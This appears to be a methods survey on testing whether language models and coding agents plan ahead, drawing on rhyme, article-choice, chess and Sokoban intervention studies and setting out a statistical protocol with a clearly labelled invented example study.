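Even a detailed written plan may have little influence on what the model does. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models playing four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. They used another language model to turn 9,696 pieces of written reasoning into search trees, which list the moves a player considered, the replies it expected and so on. Each model's trees had an average maximum depth of between 1.0 and 3.5 moves.

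The researchers then compared two ways to predict the chosen move from a tree. The deep method rated the positions at the ends of all the branches and worked backwards, assuming that each side makes its best move. The shallow method rated only the position right after each candidate move, and it predicted the moves better for every model they fitted. Only the shallow method was right on 1,236 turns, and only the deep method was right on 512.

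For three of the models, they also deleted parts of the reasoning and asked for the move again:

| What remained of the reasoning | Turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Everything except the concluding paragraphs | 0.0–2.1% |
| No conclusion and no analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| No conclusion, but the shallow analysis of the chosen move restored | 2.5–4.5% |
| No conclusion, but the shallow and deeper analysis restored | 2.1–3.7% |

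Deleting the conclusion and the longest analysis of an unchosen move changed the model's choice on at most 1.2 per cent of turns. So the written analysis of the chosen move guides the decision, but restoring the deeper part of that analysis makes almost no further difference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep look-ahead without acting on it. That may be too strong, because the shallow paragraphs can contain judgments the model reached by looking further ahead. If a model works through four moves and then writes that its first move is safe, deleting the four moves leaves that judgment in place. The experiment is also weak evidence about coding, where the agent sees real tool output between its steps. But it shows that a future step can appear in the reasoning even if the model would make the same choice without it, and a probe may be able to read the step there.

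## Change the represented future and watch the steps before it

A model may represent a future step without the representation affecting anything it does. To test for an effect, researchers change the representation, let the model continue, and compare the result with what it would otherwise have written. If the model was planning in the strict sense, both the future step and the steps that prepare for it should change.

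### A test one word long

Hanna and Ameisen ran this test on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". The test has four steps:

1. Find the representation. They searched the activations at the word "is" for features that promote the expected noun or respond most strongly to texts containing it.
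2. Remove it. Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" in cases it had previously got right.
3. Strengthen it. Where the model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely.
4. Repeat both changes with random features. Deleting random features occasionally did harm, but strengthening them didn't help.

The planning features had almost no effect on sentences that need "a", probably because "a" is far more common in English and the model can write it by default. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

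A simpler explanation would be that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the vector for "an", so strengthening one promotes the other directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planning features again while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker and hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. But they found similar results for the choice between "is" and "are" in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is much less plausible. Small models could compute how many dogs remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

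They came closer to a true swap in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun. The right measure word depends on the noun. In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for the coming noun and strengthened those for a noun from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, and larger models generally did better.

These results meet both conditions for planning, but the plan covers only a word or two. The effect also depends on the setting. The same interventions hardly changed the choice between "el" and "la" in Spanish. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the a/an features in the middle of ordinary stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

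### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers can use couplets to test whether a plan can shape a whole line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, wrote the couplet that ends in "rabbit". The team used an auxiliary network with 30 million features to trace what led to the last word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

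Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" and also changed the words before it. "Like a starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit", which removed the comparison. A second intervention suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. It changed the last word only when applied at the line break.

The team then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Some lines lead up to the new word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Others hardly do, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", which could end in hundreds of adjectives. The 70 per cent therefore measures forward planning, while the evidence that the model prepares for the word comes from individual lines.

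Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, and their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as an estimate of how common the mechanisms are.

### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model does not use

Ma and Rui looked for the same mechanism in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on the activations at the line break to predict the last word of the second line. As a negative control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text, where predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on word frequency. In the couplets, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probes predicted it far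 better than such guesses would. In the largest model of each family, probes also predicted the rhyme clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the second line.

They then used activation patching. In a couplet whose first line ends in "fright", for example, they inserted the activations from a version that ends in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". Here are the results for the largest models when they replaced the activations at every layer:

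| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the first line's last word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B scored above 7 per cent at the line break. In the others, the rhyme in the second line apparently comes directly from the end of the first line, and the probe at the line break reads a copy of the rhyme information that has almost no effect on the output.

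In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the copy to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carry produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation vector at the best layer. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

These rates come from only five pairs of couplets, and they ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs at the best layer. The prompts supplied the first three words of the second line, and the study scored only the rhyme, so the 67 per cent is evidence only of forward planning.

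### Why the rhyme studies disagree

*What's the Plan?* calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in all 23 open models it tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its measurements mostly agree with Ma and Rui's, although this claim seems to contradict them. The study steers a model by adding the average difference between lines from two rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", at a single token. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

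The disagreement is about what changing the activations at the last word of the first line shows. Those activations encode the word itself, so replacing "fright" with "fear" is much like editing the prompt. A model that doesn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line, and only then retrieves it from the first, would also switch rhymes. The line break has no rhyme of its own, so if changing the activations there changes the rhyme, that is better evidence that the model has stored a rhyme for later.

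The case for universal planning therefore depends on the words between the first line and the final rhyme. To test them, *What's the Plan?* deletes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model complete the second line. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original one.

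Hanna and Ameisen reached a different result with 985 first lines and five Qwen-3 models. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the original rhyme without steering. They also removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and steered the model toward the new rhyme again. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so the steered lines led up to it no better than the original ones.

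The two tests differ in ways that could explain this. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model during the comparison, and strong enough steering may produce the new rhyme whatever words come before it. *What's the Plan?* removes the steering, which makes its test more sensitive, but the topic could still affect the result. If a first line ends in "night", the second may well mention stars, and "light" is then a natural last word even if the model never planned it.

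Ma and Rui's prompts could help settle this. One of their pairs ends in "dark" and "night", which set the same scene but have different rhymes. If second lines after "night" still led to "light" more often than those after "dark", the topic would be a poor explanation.

Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over short phrases. Strengthening a feature for "night" or "dream" in an ordinary story sometimes produced "in the night" or "a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and had preceding words that fit it. Their conclusion that these models seldom plan several tokens ahead seems better supported than the claim that planning is universal, at least until someone controls for topic.

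The two studies agree more closely on shorter plans. *What's the Plan?* also steered models at the question mark in questions with answers such as "eye" or "heart". Steering from "eye" toward "heart" made all 23 models write "an" less often and "a" more often before the answer. This test requires only a shift in frequency, which is easier than choosing the right article and may explain why small models pass it but fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

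### Planning toward the wrong code

Nainani and colleagues applied their two criteria, future-token encoding and precursor influence, to Gemma-2-2B on short Python problems. Testing every feature at every layer and token would take about 42 million interventions per prompt, so they started with a smaller set of features that accounts for at least 60 per cent of the next-token prediction. They could classify 24 of 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solves, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

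In one problem, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In Python this requires a comma followed by an extra argument that ends in "x[1]". When the model was about to write the comma, a feature was already promoting the "1". Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. The "1" never appeared, and the code failed its tests. The comma has the same role as "an" before "accountant".

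The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In some of the failures it had a plan, but for the wrong code. One problem asks for the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The base model's features promoted both the "2" that the correct formula needs and a minus sign that belongs to an incorrect one, and the model wrote the incorrect formula. Suppressing the features for the minus sign made it write the correct one. A study that looked for plans only in successful runs would miss such cases. (The planning problems may also be harder, so the base model's lower score on them doesn't show that it is worse at planning.)

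One of the planning labels is doubtful. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions, before the prompt names the number to compute. Activations can't depend on later words, so this feature can't represent part of the tetrahedral formula. Suppressing it did change the code, perhaps because it affects the model's general preference for formulas. Features at later tokens may still represent a plan, but this example shows that a feature can meet both criteria without representing one.

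The same pipeline found no planning when Gemma-2-2B completed the "grab it" couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last word. So Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B seem to rhyme the same line in different ways.

### Chess and Sokoban

Planning is easier to test in games because researchers can work out the best future moves without looking inside the network. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version of it did not. They then made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's.

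Next, they copied activations from the changed board into the original, one square at a time. Replacing the layer 10 activations at the square where the player's following move would land lowered the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 comparison squares averaged 0.55.

They also zeroed one of about 1.5 million attention weights, the one that links the square of the later move to the square of the present move. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

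The weaker network makes this test convincing because an obvious cue would probably influence both networks, and the selection removes most such cases. The rhyme studies have no equivalent. For a coding agent, a small model given the same log could serve as the weaker network.

The selection also means that the result applies to positions where look-ahead is most likely. The opponent replies on the square where the first move landed in 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, and the effects are weaker in the other puzzles. Cruz later found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves rather than one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the same tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" to argue that learned habits can override look-ahead.

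In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on the game. A probe on its activations predicted the direction in which boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90 per cent accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they made the smallest change to the activations that raises the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level α:

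h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / (p·p)

Here h is the activation vector and p holds the probe's weights. If the score h·p is 4, α is 30 and p·p is 2, the change adds 13p to h, and the new score is 4 + 13 × 2 = 30. If the score is already above α, h stays the same.

They did the same for three other probes. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false predictions, and 100 is perfect:

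| What the probe predicts | F1 | Interventions that changed the behaviour to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The next box is fairly easy to predict, but changing its representation has little effect. The network seems to act on the boxes' directions, and the other labels may be readable only because they are related to those directions. The 49.3 per cent success rate understates the effect, because some of the chosen directions would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

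The game also requires preparation, because a box moves up only if the player stands below it, so a different push often requires different steps beforehand. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the network's algorithm. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it can erase the end of a failing path so that another can take its place. This is stronger evidence than a probe combined with an intervention, because it explains how the network builds the plan.

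### What an intervention can break, create or miss

Strong steering can disrupt a model so badly that the planned item disappears along with everything else. In one of Nainani and colleagues' "can't say" cases, the model mostly repeated "the". Taufeeque and colleagues found that a high steering strength (α) can cause random actions, while a low one may have no effect. Results are therefore more convincing when they cover a range of strengths and are compared with random changes of the same size than when they come only from the best setting.

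An intervention can also insert a plan the model would never have formed. When a representation of "green" was inserted at the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote lines ending in "green" for poems where it does not rhyme. This shows that the model can follow a word placed there, but not that it normally puts one there itself. Ma and Rui raise the same question about Gemma-3-27B. A study therefore needs to remove the model's own representation as well as swap in another, because removal tests the plan the model had.

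If the earlier steps don't change, the researcher may have intervened in the wrong place. In Gemma-3-27B, patching any one attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching the top five produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time, so a researcher who stopped at three would have missed the mechanism. In Sokoban, changing the activations at one square leaves the old plan in place at the others. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

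A null result is more informative if the same intervention works somewhere else. In Llama-3.1-70B, the swap at the line break succeeded 2 per cent of the time, while the same kind of swap at the last word succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Without the second result, a faulty method could explain the first.

### The same test for a coding agent

None of the studies covered here runs this test on a coding agent. Nainani and colleagues use coding problems, but the model writes a single function without tools. Arghal and colleagues patched an agent's activations, but only in a grid, where there are no files to read or code to edit.

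The experiment could start with the date-parser attempts described earlier. In 36 of 40 continuations of attempt A, the agent edits the validation function first, while in 36 of 40 continuations of attempt F, it edits the helper first. Suppose the name of the function the agent will edit doesn't yet appear in either log. The experimenter would insert F's representation of the target into A at step 20, continue the run 40 times, and record which file the agent opens first and which function it edits first. Because the two logs differ in length and wording, copying whole activation vectors could transfer much more than the target. It may be better to average the activations over many attempts with each target and add the difference, as *What's the Plan?* does with rhymes.

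Suppose the share of the helper's first edits that are in A rises from 4 of 40 to 24 of 40. The increase is 0.50, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/40 + 0.6 × 0.4/40), or about 0.09, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But this result covers only one attempt, and the variation among Ma and Rui's couplets suggests that the experiment needs many attempts.

The interpretation depends on what else changes:

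| First file the agent opens | First function it edits | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The helper's | The helper | A plan, unless reading the file explains the edit |
| Same as before | The helper | The representation affects the edit but not this preparatory step |
| The helper's | Same as before | The intervention changed only what the agent reads next |
| Same as before | Same as before | No plan, the wrong site or too weak a change |

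The first row needs another control, because an agent that opens the helper's file may edit the helper just because its code is now in the log. To check this, the experimenter leaves the activations alone and replaces the agent's next command with one that opens the helper's file. If about 24 of 40 continuations then edit the helper, the activation swap may have only changed the next command. If only 8 do, the represented target influences the edits in a way that the file's contents don't explain.

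Inserting activations from another attempt with the *same* target should change nothing, and inserting a random vector of equal size should not favour the helper. The agent should also keep issuing valid commands. If it writes its reasoning, the experimenter needs to check whether the new target appears there first ("I'll look at the helper"), because that sentence may cause the later steps.

Long plans are scarce in couplets, but that may not hold for coding agents. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes. Developers often train coding agents this way, and an agent that opens the wrong files has fewer steps left for the fix.

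## Put the checks in order and decide what may be claimed

To find out whether a coding agent represents its later edits before making them, a researcher can run most of the checks on logs and recorded activations. Resampling and interventions come last because they take thousands of extra continuations, and an earlier check may show that they aren't worth running.

| Stage | Main cost | Stop, or weaken the claim, if |
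|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the labels | Reading logs, running tests | A trivial guess is almost always right |
| 2. Collect repeated runs | Thousands of agent runs, unless public data will do | Too few tasks have mixed outcomes |
| 3. Fix the checkpoints by turn | Almost nothing | Few runs get that far, or most logs already name the edit |
| 4. Run the baselines | A little computing time | The baselines leave almost nothing to explain |
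| 5. Add activations | One pass of the model over each log | The probe adds nothing within tasks |
| 6. Resample | Thousands of continuations | Replays fail, or attempts at a task barely differ in value or next edit |
| 7. Intervene | Thousands more, under several conditions | The edit doesn't change, or a random vector changes it as often |

### Labels, runs and checkpoints

The study needs two labels. The success label records whether the code passes the tests 25 steps later, which makes the results comparable with published ones. The edit label records which function the agent edits next, and only this label can support a claim about edits.

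The edit label has a practical difficulty. Function names differ between repositories, so a probe trained on other tasks can't have one output per function. It can instead score how well an activation matches a candidate function:

score = h · (Wc)

Here h is the agent's activation, c is the model's average activation over the candidate's code when it reads that code alone, and W is a trained matrix. With 2,048-entry vectors, W has about 4.2 million entries, enough to make memorising the training data a risk. Restricting W to rank 8 leaves about 33,000 numbers to train.

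Silva and colleagues have published up to ten attempts per task, with the state of the code after every change, so the first five stages can start without running an agent. Anyone who collects new runs should keep the model, agent program, temperature and step limit fixed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that one coding model solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at temperature 0, so runs at the two settings shouldn't be pooled as if they came from one agent. Repeated runs are still needed at temperature 0, because success rates varied from one set of runs to the next even at that setting.

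Checkpoints go at fixed turns, such as 5, 10 and 20, because a cut at a fraction of the run leaks its final length.

### How many tasks the study needs

Take a task with P failures and N successes, which gives PN pairs. If the probe's scores have nothing to do with the outcomes, the number of correctly ordered pairs has a variance of PN(P + N + 1)/12. Adding the variances over tasks, taking the square root and dividing by the total number of pairs gives the chance spread of within-task AUROC, the formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use:

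spread = √(Σ PN(P + N + 1)/12) / Σ PN

For 50 tasks with five failures and five successes each, the spread is √(50 × 25 × 11/12) / (50 × 25) = 33.9 / 1,250 = 0.027. The smallest effect a study would detect four times in five is about 0.5 + 2.80 × spread, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 (for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level) and 0.84 (for 80 per cent power).

| Tasks | Outcomes in each task | Chance spread | Smallest AUROC detectable at 80% power |
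|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 and 5 | 0.027 | 0.576 |
| 50 | 9 and 1 | 0.045 | 0.626 |
| 200 | 5 and 5 | 0.014 | 0.538 |
| 200 | 9 and 1 | 0.023 | 0.563 |

A task that always succeeds or always fails has PN = 0, so it adds nothing to either sum, even after ten more attempts with the same result. Such tasks still count in a pooled score, which is one reason a pooled study can look much larger than it is.

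The study's size should therefore depend on how many tasks are expected to be mixed, meaning that they produce both successes and failures. If an agent solves a task with probability q, the chance that r independent attempts include both outcomes is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For q = 0.9, that is 18 per cent with two attempts and 65 per cent with ten.

Published results can give a rough estimate of the share of tasks with mixed outcomes, where some attempts succeed and others fail. Many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and some also report pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Subtracting pass^k from pass@k gives the share of tasks with mixed outcomes in k attempts. Of two agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, one had a pass@5 of 76.2 per cent and a pass^5 of 49.1 per cent, and the other had 52.9 and 15.5 per cent, so about 27 and 37 per cent of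 tasks would be mixed. At those rates, getting 200 mixed tasks would require 540 to 740 tasks, more than the 500 in SWE-Bench-Verified.

Real tasks are also less balanced than five and five. In the Laguna runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 203 mixed tasks, but a memory limit made them drop the longer runs, which left 142 tasks. Their standard error was 0.0193, about what 98 perfectly balanced tasks would give.

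To save money, the researcher can run every task three times as a pilot, then collect ten new runs only for tasks with mixed results. The analysis should use only the new runs, because the researcher chose the tasks by their pilot outcomes. The conclusion then covers only tasks that this agent sometimes solves.

### Intervals, many tests and the best layer

Runs of the same task resemble each other, so error margins should come from resampling tasks. The researcher draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn task, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores. To compare a probe with a baseline, the researcher should score both on the same draws and compute the interval for the difference between their scores.

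To test against chance, the researcher shuffles the outcomes within each task and recomputes the score B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

This version is one-sided. A two-sided test compares distances from 0.5 instead.

Testing many layers and horizons makes it likely that some result will look good by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Silva and colleagues test five layers and 51 horizons, which requires 255 probes for each property.

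The Holm correction accounts for running many tests. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Five layers and four turns make 20 tests, so the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0025. That takes at least 399 shuffles, since B shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). The correction also raises the smallest effect detectable in any one test from 0.576 to about 0.605 for the 50 balanced tasks.

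Reporting only the best layer inflates the score. If 20 independent probes carry no signal and their scores have a spread of 0.027, the best will score about 0.55 on average. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of tasks and scoring it on another removes the inflation. It also leaves a single test, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

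*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights as a further control. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies. A randomised network still transforms its input text, so its activations can reflect the length of a log or a repeated command. For a coding agent, this control shows how much a probe can predict from the log without anything the model learned in training.

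### Fix the analysis in advance

The researcher should write down the labels, checkpoints, main comparison and stopping rules before looking at any test result. Bulut did this in dated amendments and kept to them even when the results were inconvenient. One pilot check required agreement in all eight cases, and only seven agreed, so Bulut recorded a failure. Bulut didn't run another analysis because it had too few usable events to meet the rule written beforehand.

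Writing the possible conclusions in advance also helps. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) set out the wording for three possible outcomes before an experiment and later added the results without changing the rules. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or post hoc with a rule written before the result. It reports one gain of 6.4 points as "unclear" because the preregistered threshold was 8.25. Exploratory analysis is still worthwhile, but readers need to know which results came from it.

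The plan should also define a convincing null result. A score that doesn't differ significantly from 0.5 may only mean that the study was small. To conclude that any effect is below 0.55, for example, the researcher has to choose that margin beforehand and then find that the whole 90 per cent interval lies below it. If the estimate is 0.51, the interval's upper limit is about 0.53 with 200 balanced tasks, which is below the margin, but 0.555 with 50 tasks, which is above it. Bulut set no such margin and so reports "absences of detected gain".

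Even a tight interval around 0.5 doesn't rule out a plan that forms later, that a linear probe misses or that every attempt shares.

### An invented study

*All the data in this example are invented.* An agent attempts 500 tasks ten times each. The researcher uses 100 tasks to choose the layer and keeps the other 400 for the test. The checkpoint is at the start of turn 20. The probe for the success label has a pooled AUROC of 0.82.

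| Comparison | AUROC | What a careful author could write |
|---|---|---|
| All runs that reach turn 20 | 0.82 | "Activations at turn 20 predict whether the code will pass 25 steps later." |
| Only runs whose code still fails | 0.75 | "They also predict which failing code will later pass." |
| Failing code, same task | 0.62 | "They help to predict which attempts at the same task will succeed." |
| Same task and same visible cues | 0.57 | "They contain information about the attempt beyond the cues we measured." |
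| Same task and same value | 0.50 | Nothing new, because the score has to be 0.50 here |

The probe's score falls from 0.82 to 0.75 when it can no longer gain from detecting that the code already passes. A question-only baseline scores 0.72 on the same failing code, so most of the 0.75 could come from task difficulty. These results alone would support claims about tasks, but not about individual attempts.

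The score of 0.62 comes from 150 tasks, each with three attempts that later pass and three that don't. Its standard error is 0.021, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.58 to 0.66. Matching attempts on test status, repeated failures and length leaves 125 groups of two successes and two failures. The score is then 0.57, with a standard error of 0.029 and an interval of 0.51 to 0.63. Because this interval only just excludes the chance level of 0.5, the evidence for information beyond the cues is thin, and the author should say so. If the interval had included 0.5, the author would have had to fall back on the preceding, weaker claim.

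The 0.50 in the last row is no evidence against a plan. To go further, the study has to use the edit label.

In 80 tasks, three attempts edit one function and three edit another, and neither function's name appears in any log by turn 20. The probe for the edit label on the agent's activations has a within-task AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for a probe on a second model given the same logs, a difference of 0.07 (interval 0.02 to 0.12). The author can write: "Before the function's name appears in the log, the agent's activations help predict which function it will edit next, beyond what we could recover from the text with another model." If the two probes had scored the same, resampling would still have been useful for the success label, but the case for an intervention would have been much weaker.

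To resample, the researcher takes two attempts with matching cues from each of 60 tasks and continues each attempt 32 times, for 3,840 continuations in total. The success probe gives the higher score to the attempt with the higher measured value in 39 of the 60 tasks, or 65 per cent (interval 52 to 76). Noise in the measured values pulls this figure towards 50 per cent. The researcher can now claim that the activations track the prospects of the attempt. The next edit is also largely settled, since in 78 of the 120 attempts at least 80 per cent of the continuations edit the same function first.

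These conclusions depend on the continuations being faithful. Shen and colleagues therefore required that at least 70 per cent of the selected runs replay exactly, that two rounds of sampling from the same prefix agree closely, and that fewer than 35 per cent of continuations run out of steps. Their main model passed every check. With a weaker model, 58 per cent of continuations ran out of steps, so they used its curves only to repeat their result about language-model judges and left its restart results out of the main findings.

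**Intervention.** From each of 30 settled attempts, the researcher runs 40 continuations under each of five conditions, 6,000 in all: no change, the other function's representation, a representation of the same function from another attempt, a random vector, and a forced command that opens the other function's file. With no change, 12 per cent of first edits go to the other function. Swapping in the other function's representation raises this to 34 per cent, a rise of 22 points (interval 13 to 31). The share is 12 per cent with the same-function representation, 13 per cent with the random vector and 18 per cent with the forced command. But the share of continuations that open the other function's file first rises only from 14 to 17 per cent when its representation is swapped in, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

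The author can write: "Changing the represented function changes which function the agent edits. We did not detect a change in how the agent prepares for the edit." This result does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, because their second condition concerns the steps before the planned one. The first file may have been the wrong step to measure, so the next experiment could measure searches or test commands instead, with the choice made before the experiment is run.

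*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) offers some precedent for intervening on an agent's history. It patched activations to find which parts of the history carry a fact about a file to the agent's action. It compared later mentions of that file with an equal number of randomly chosen mentions of other files, and resampled whole episodes to compute its intervals. But that fact was already in the history, while a planning study has to patch information about something that hasn't happened yet.

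### Questions for a reviewer

- How many tasks had both outcomes, and what is the within-task score?
- What does repeating the present label score at each horizon?
- Could someone have computed every input at the checkpoint, without knowing how long the run would last?
- How many layers, turns, horizons and labels did the authors try, and which data did they use to choose the one they report?
- Do the intervals come from resampling tasks, or from treating runs or tokens as independent?
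- What do a cue-only model, a second model reading the same log, and a copy with random weights score?
- Had the agent or a tool already named the edit?
- If the result is null, what is the smallest effect that the study could have detected?
- If there was an intervention, did the authors also remove the model's own representation, and did the earlier steps change to suit the new one?
- Which analyses did the authors fix before they saw the results?

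*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that prompts a language model to check whether a written explanation gives explicit evidence for each item on a list. A similar tool could check for evidence on these questions. It would find missing evidence more reliably than bad evidence, so a person would still have to read the methods.

### Which wording the evidence allows

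*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the term "rung mismatch" for a claim that requires stronger causal evidence than the method supplies. The mismatch often comes from the choice of verb. "Predicts" requires only a correlation, while "uses", "relies on" and "plans" imply that changing the representation would change the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends using probes mainly to find hypotheses for causal tests.

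Each wording below applies only to the agent, tasks and horizon in the study. The rows on prospects and those on edits need separate evidence, so a study can support the wording about an edit without showing that the model tracks its prospects.

| Evidence | Permitted wording | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled score above chance on new tasks | "The outcome is predictable from the activations" | Easy tasks, or code that already passes |
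| Score above chance among code that still fails | "The activations predict which failing code will pass" | Easy tasks, or code that is nearly right |
| Within-task score above 0.5 at a fixed turn | "The activations help to predict which attempts succeed" | Visible progress or repetition |
| Gain over the cues and over a second model with the same log | "The activations add information that we could not recover from the log" | A cue that both baselines missed |
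| Attempts with matching cues ranked by measured value | "The model tracks its prospects" | A learned impression of the position, with no future step in it |
| Steering that signal changes persistence or backtracking | "The model's estimate of its prospects affects its behaviour" | The same |
| A specific edit predicted before the log names it, beyond a script and a second model | "The activations contain information about this edit" | Information that the model doesn't use |
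| Swapping the representation changes the edit, and control vectors don't | "The represented edit influences what the model does" | A preference that acts only when the model writes the edit |
| Removing or swapping it also changes the earlier steps to match, and the next command alone doesn't explain this | "The model plans this step" | An intervention that creates a plan the model wouldn't form, if only the swap works |
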